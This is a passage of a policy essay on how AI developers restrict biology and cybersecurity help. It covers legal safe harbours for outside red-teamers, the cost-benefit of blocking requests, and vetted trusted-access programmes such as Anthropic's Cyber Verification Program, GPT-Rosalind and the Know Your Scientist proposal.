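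Longpre and colleagues also describe effects on researchers who keep their accounts. Some wait to see what happens to others before starting, and some share a finding only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish. Researchers may also choose milder tests over dangerous ones, which would leave the most serious risks with the least outside testing. This evidence comes from informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues had with each other and with other researchers they work with. As they point out, the sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely, so it can't show how much research never happened.

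"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company alone wouldn't decide what counts as good faith. In a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these testers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

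Attackers might pose as testers. The legal promise would give them little, because it protects only people who can later show they followed the rules, and it doesn't cover crimes. The technical promise is riskier, because a dangerous answer can do harm before anyone reviews the case. Advance approval reduces that risk but brings back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to remove.

The practices of ordinary security research also suit biology poorly. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period for keeping a flaw confidential, which gives a company time to fix it. A developer can fix a weakness in its safeguard, but it can't withdraw dangerous biological information once someone has published it. A safe harbour for biology would need to let testers report that a safeguard failed while keeping the model's answer confidential indefinitely.

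Developers have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same authors, found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the earlier review of seven companies, so it doesn't independently confirm that review's findings.

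In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company through which outsiders report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the voluntary framework also covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour, whom older security policies often leave out. HackerOne's announcement names no AI developer that had adopted the framework, and the commitments it lists don't include protecting accounts from suspension.

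Companies have also opened new ways to report problems. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of certain safety problems, but it left jailbreaks out of the public programme. Researchers can apply to join its occasional private campaigns on biological risks. Anthropic's July programme accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. These programmes give testers somewhere to send findings, but Longpre and colleagues asked for a general promise that covers research the company didn't invite.

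### Whether a later release would have been better

Anthropic defends its broad biology blocks by saying that the alternative was a later release for everyone. This is a good defense for the first few weeks. Under a delay, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8. With the early release, they still had Opus 4.8 for biology and could use Fable 5 for other work. They were frustrated that they couldn't fully use the better model, but most were no worse off than under a delay.

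The reply does not apply to blocks that better classifiers would leave in place. The classifier that Anthropic introduced in August still blocked professional research by design, so holding Fable 5 back until then would not have helped a virologist. For professional biologists, the relevant alternative to the block was fuller access for people like them.

Anthropic had more than two choices, since it had already used that alternative in cybersecurity. On the day it released Fable 5, it gave selected partners the less restricted Mythos 5 for defensive work. A similar arrangement for biologists at launch would have reduced the burden on them without delaying the model for everyone else. But such an arrangement takes time to set up, and it might not have reached the researcher in Nigeria or the virologist in Taiwan.

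The hidden limits on AI research are a better test of the argument from speed. Anthropic used the same reasoning there, saying that visible safeguards take time to get right, but after complaints it began introducing them within the week. A short delay might therefore have avoided the episode, although the rushed safeguards were probably less precise than they would have been with more time.

### When an open model will answer

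The researcher in Nigeria asked what a safeguard achieves if it only sends people to another system with different rules. Testing by SecureBio supports the researcher's concern, as even the strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half of SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts. Moussouris argues that the US controls did not slow attackers, who could use open and foreign models while defenders lost their best tools.

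But if an open model is good enough for an attacker, it may be good enough for a defender too. The earlier condition for blocking a request shows what follows. It compared $m \times \Delta p \times H$, the expected harm that a block prevents, with $(1-m) \times B$, the benefit that legitimate users lose. Let $f$ be the share of the closed model's help that the best open model can't supply, and let $s$ be what it costs a researcher to switch. Blocking then does more good than harm when

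$$m \times f\,\Delta p \times H > (1-m) \times (fB + s).$$

If switching to an open model costs nothing, $f$ cancels out. A good open model reduces the harm prevented and the benefit lost in the same proportion, so a block that was justified before is still justified, though less is at stake. But switching does cost something. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong block used to cost a researcher $20, and that an open model now supplies 90% of the help but costs $5 to find and check. The researcher's loss falls to $7, while the harm prevented falls to a tenth of what it was. The closed model's answer would have to be three and a half times as dangerous as before to justify the block.

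Attackers have to switch too, but a determined one won't give up over $5 worth of effort. Defenders may also face obstacles that attackers don't, such as an employer's rules about which models they can use on confidential code. Moussouris's argument is strongest where such obstacles are large, and nobody seems to have measured them.

If SecureBio is right that closed models lead open ones by only about four months, the delay from a block is useful mainly if people use it to repair software or prepare other defences. It would therefore make sense to restrict the newest abilities most tightly and relax the rules as open models catch up.

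Anthropic's cybersecurity policy partly works this way. The company aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and it regards finding easier flaws as mostly useful to defenders. In the same post, Anthropic applies the idea to jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would give an attacker nothing because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

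A similar rule for biology would need evidence on each kind of task, because the lead could average four months but be much longer on the tasks that matter most to an attacker. The metagenomics comparison shows that open models can summarise research well on one harmless question, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could guide a team through months of difficult laboratory work. If companies each relax their rules because a rival has done so, they could also end up with no safeguards.

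When a safeguard drives biologists to open models, developers also can't see what they do there, which makes it harder to notice the few who mean harm. Anthropic found the scientists in its September report because they were using Claude. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen the work.

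## Giving vetted specialists fuller access

Trusted access could let a developer answer questions from biologists who now turn to open models, while still monitoring for misuse. Vetting relies on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a job at a vaccine laboratory or a client's written permission for a security test. This evidence is useful as long as legitimate users are more likely than attackers to have it, even if it doesn't prove what someone intends.

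### How much vetting can change

In the invented example of a biology classifier, about one flagged request in 1,050 came from an attacker. Suppose the developer vets the people behind those requests and approves 90% of the legitimate ones and 5% of the attackers. To get the odds that an approved request is malicious, we multiply the old odds by the ratio of the two approval rates:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}050} \times \frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx \frac{1}{19{,}000}.$$

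So even imperfect vetting makes a request 18 times less likely to be malicious, which lets the developer answer more dangerous questions. With a $20 loss for each wrong block, the earlier limit was to block answers that raised an attacker's chance of success by more than about 1 in 5 million. For approved users, that limit rises to about 1 in 260,000, or about 1 in 2,600 if the answer is worth $2,000 to a professional. Trusted access is therefore a reason to loosen safeguards but not to remove them, since answers above the limit should stay blocked even for approved users.

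The result depends heavily on the 5%, which is hard to measure because an attacker who passes the checks looks like any other approved user.

### Published designs

Wybitul's 2025 paper on access controls describes the simplest design, in which the developer sorts content into risk categories and allows only verified users to get answers in the sensitive ones. A classifier still has to identify the topic of each request, but it no longer has to infer the user's intent.

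*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system based on the rules against money laundering. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, turn away people on sanctions lists and watch for suspicious payments. Feldman and colleagues would apply similar checks to specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins.

Researchers would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity and role and vouch for the project. The tool's host would accept endorsements only from institutions it trusts. It would also reject anyone on government sanctions or terrorist lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

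Once someone has access, software would compare the tool's output with known pathogens and hazardous functions. After a match, the host could freeze the output while a person checks it against the user's declared purpose. For example, a researcher working on influenza vaccines would naturally produce sequences that resemble viral proteins. The same output from someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes would get a closer review. The host would also look for suspicious patterns over time, but a person would have to decide whether to suspend an account.

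An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tool could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would share a list of banned users so people couldn't escape a ban by switching tools.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI, starts with the tool instead of the user and sorts biological tools into four risk levels. Under this framework, anyone could download a tool at the lowest level, but users of the others would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

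The requirements can be looser if the developer keeps the tool on its own computers and lets people use it only over the internet. The developer can then monitor how people use it, and users can't remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the model.

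Both frameworks need some adapting for chatbots. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their main models on their own computers, so they can't use hosting as a further way to loosen the rules and must instead vary what the model will answer. As Feldman and colleagues point out, the general public has many legitimate uses for a chatbot but little reason to use a tool that could design a pandemic pathogen. A company can't reasonably ask every chatbot user for an institution's endorsement, but it can ask for one from people who want restricted help.

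### Anthropic's programme for security specialists

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules for trusted access in cybersecurity. In the six months before October 2026, it ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals fewer restrictions on weaker models. On October 6, Anthropic announced a larger version of the second programme, with three tiers that all include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

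| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
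| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's own testing team must prove that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also show its testers' skills and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

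Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. A firm that tests its clients' networks needs a second approval, and may give those clients only finished work that its own staff have reviewed.

Anthropic still prohibits some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The programme doesn't change the biology safeguards. Classifiers may also still block work that an approved user's tier allows. Outsiders could measure how often this happens by running a fixed set of permitted tasks from an approved account, as researchers have done with ordinary accounts.

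The help page gives no fixed length for a grant, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw one at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. The requirements can change too. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set a target of seven business days for reviewing every application. The newer version, which also covers November's Mythos 5.2, has a shorter target for Defense Access and a longer one for Red Team Access. According to that version, Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Neither version gives the average wait or the number of applications, approvals or detected cases of abuse. Readers therefore can't tell from either version whether Anthropic approves most of the defenders who apply, or how often it has approved someone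 it shouldn't have.

When Anthropic launched a wider cyber defence effort on October 8, it said that the Glasswing partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk hadn't yet fallen enough (Anthropic, 2026). Someone still has to check and repair each flaw, so giving more people a better tool for finding them may not help much by itself.

### Programmes for biologists

Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In August 2026, it announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, but kept researchers in biology and chemistry on its Opus models. The head of a research group had to verify their position at an academic or nonprofit institution to qualify, so Anthropic was already checking some biologists' credentials without loosening the safeguards for them.

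In the same announcement, the company said it was working with the US government on a programme to let life scientists use Mythos models. It had enrolled the first participants but didn't say how many. The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September, with standard and high-risk grants.

OpenAI began offering a specialised biology model in April, at first only to approved business customers in the United States, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Since September 11, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to use it. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. The announcement doesn't say how long access lasts or how many organisations have applied.

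Researchers without access to GPT-Rosalind may lose less on some tasks than on others. The original version beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 kinds of task in LABBench2, which tests research skills, with the largest gain in planning how to copy and assemble DNA. OpenAI also gives everyone a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

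OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers looser model safeguards and more detailed answers on dual-use subjects to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. It says it considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety and the intended use, but it doesn't list the evidence an institution needs. A laboratory therefore can't easily judge its chances before applying, whereas a security firm can check itself against Anthropic's list.

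### Credentials do not prove good intent

A credential shows what someone can do and who employs them, but not what they intend. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check of his qualifications. Many Soviet scientists at Biopreparat didn't know its real purpose, so they could have answered a developer's questions honestly without revealing it. The users in Anthropic's September cases were also working scientists.

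Vetting applicants only for expertise could even favor the more dangerous ones, if Righetti is right that biologists who could make a virus are more likely to try than equally capable people without a science degree.

Feldman and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution, and that no access system fully solves the problem of a malicious insider. They mainly hope to deter lone attackers and make misuse easier to trace. They also note that financial crime investigators have found ways to detect well-resourced people who hide behind complicated company structures.

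Monitoring helps most when people do something that doesn't fit their declared purpose. It's much weaker when they lie about their purpose but act consistently with the lie. Someone who claims to be working on influenza vaccines and then produces influenza proteins looks like a vaccine researcher, whatever they plan to do next.

Evidence about the project may therefore be more useful than evidence about the person. In cybersecurity, the owner of a network can confirm that they authorised an attack on it. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who might catch a disease. The closest thing is approval from a biosafety committee, but the committee may know only what the researcher told it.

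### Shared and stolen accounts

An attacker who can't pass the checks might borrow or steal an approved account, and this becomes more likely the more users an organisation has. If each account had an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), an organisation with 75 users would have about a 7% chance of at least one theft, and one with 25 users about 2.5%. This is a good reason for Anthropic to limit the number of users in its upper two tiers. If an organisation on its developer platform exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

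Other rules make a stolen login less useful. Organisations with Defense Access may use access keys for their software only if the keys expire within seven days, and after December 15 they can't use them at all. For the upper tiers, Anthropic also wants users to have background checks and to work on devices that the organisation controls. It can enforce the key rule through its own systems, but for the background checks it relies largely on organisations' attestations.

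A thief could still copy a lot of dangerous answers in seven days. But theft should be easier to detect than an insider's bad intent, because a thief will probably use the account differently from its owner. Feldman and colleagues list unexpected access patterns among the signs a host should look for.

### Researchers whom the checks leave out

Anthropic lets independent security researchers apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access, so someone who develops exploits alone can't get the tier designed for that work. Both of OpenAI's biology programmes accept only organisations, which rules out people like the virologist in Taiwan with a personal account. For almost five months, researchers outside the United States couldn't get GPT-Rosalind, whatever their credentials.

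Trusted access could even leave these people worse off than before. In the earlier example, the developer approved 90% of legitimate users and 5% of attackers. Among the people left without approval, about one in 110 flagged requests is malicious, nearly ten times the earlier rate of one in 1,050. This gives the developer more reason to block the group's requests, even though nobody in the group has become more dangerous. The developer may also hear fewer complaints, because its largest customers already have the access they need.

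Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor independent researchers, vet them and take responsibility for what they do. But a university has little to gain from sponsoring a stranger, and its reputation could suffer if that person misused the tool. Feldman and colleagues also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university might refuse only because its lawyers are cautious or because nobody there knows the applicant.

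Carter and Butchello treat fair access as one of two central principles, and want criteria that any researcher with a legitimate use can meet, even in unusual circumstances. Anthropic's rules for small security firms are an example of how this might work. A firm without an accreditation can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers and has recently done this kind of work. A biology programme could accept publications and a reference from a collaborator instead of a large institution's endorsement.

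Some people need only the model's results. In October, Anthropic began offering free, regular security scans to open-source projects, so the volunteers who maintain them can learn about flaws without access to a less restricted model. A company could similarly run a single analysis for a biologist, though this would work less well for a project that takes months of questions.

### Companies and one government decide who qualifies

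The US government helps to review applications for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier and is helping to set up its access for life scientists. The earlier October version of Anthropic's cyber page also listed reasons it might turn an organisation down, including the legal environment where the organisation operates, the risk that somebody could force it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A strong security team could therefore be rejected because of where it is based. The government can also cut off access that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic's vetted partners lost Mythos 5 under the June export controls.

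There is a case for involving a government in vetting. It may have intelligence that a research institute is a front, which a company couldn't easily find out. Unlike a company's review team, it also answers to courts and voters, though this does little to reassure applicants in other countries.

Rejected applicants to the Cyber Verification Program can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic's page doesn't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, but their proposal for a shared list of banned users would make appeals more important, because one company's mistake could shut someone out of every major tool, whereas now that person can go to another company.

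Carter and Butchello ask for criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. Published criteria would make it easier to see when a company treated similar applicants differently, but only if somebody outside the company could look at the decisions. Developers could also share the power to approve people. Longpre and colleagues would let independent bodies approve testers, and those bodies could vouch for biologists too.

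### Monitoring exposes unpublished work

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a French trade press report, said that specialists in the programme accept closer surveillance in return for models without their filters, though the filters are in fact loosened, not removed. By default, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data and have people review conversations that its automated systems flag.

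Those records could be very sensitive. A penetration tester's conversations might describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, and a similar rule in biology could expose a drug company's best compound before the company has applied for a patent. The companies that would hold the records also build scientific products, so researchers may reasonably ask who can see their work.

Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. The second option seems safer, because a record would still exist if investigators needed it. A developer that keeps no record loses much of its ability to spot misuse that unfolds slowly, and has to rely more on its original decision to approve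 the customer.

### The comparison with licences for dangerous pathogens

Governments already vet people who work with dangerous pathogens, and Feldman and colleagues use the US Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent. Federal law determines which pathogens and toxins the program covers and bars certain people from access to them. Laboratories must register, name a responsible official and control who can reach the material. The Department of Justice runs a security check on each person, but the laboratory decides who has access day to day.

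Trusted access could divide the work in much the same way, with a government or developer setting the minimum requirements and institutions supervising their own staff. The precedent also shows that many scientists will accept vetting when the danger is clear. Under US regulations, a person's approval to work with these pathogens lasts at most three years, so someone has to review it again. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages don't mention a similar limit.

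But the pathogen programme controls physical samples that a laboratory can lock up in a known building and destroy when a project ends. Anyone can copy a model's answer, and closing an account doesn't take back what the user has learned. Because withdrawing access later achieves less for AI, the initial vetting has to be more reliable.

Restricted access also affects people the pathogen rules don't cover. The Select Agent Program covers a fixed list, so most biologists never need its approval. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous questions. Anthropic's Fable models block professional biology and drug development in general, including work by people who will never handle a listed organism. A researcher can therefore be legally free to do an experiment but unable to discuss it with the best available model.

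A laboratory that ignores federal pathogen rules can face prosecution, while trusted access is mostly a matter of company policy. Someone who fails a developer's checks can download an open model instead, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't work for tools that anyone can run at home. They suggest that governments could use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most dangerous biological tools on their developers' computers. That might slow the spread of such tools, but it wouldn't affect those already released.

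AI developers have one advantage over the officials who license laboratories. An inspector sees a laboratory only occasionally, but a developer that keeps records can review every request from an approved account. The developer could notice within days that a vaccine project had turned into something else, if the change showed in the requests. Judging by Anthropic's September cases, the change often might not show in highly technical work.
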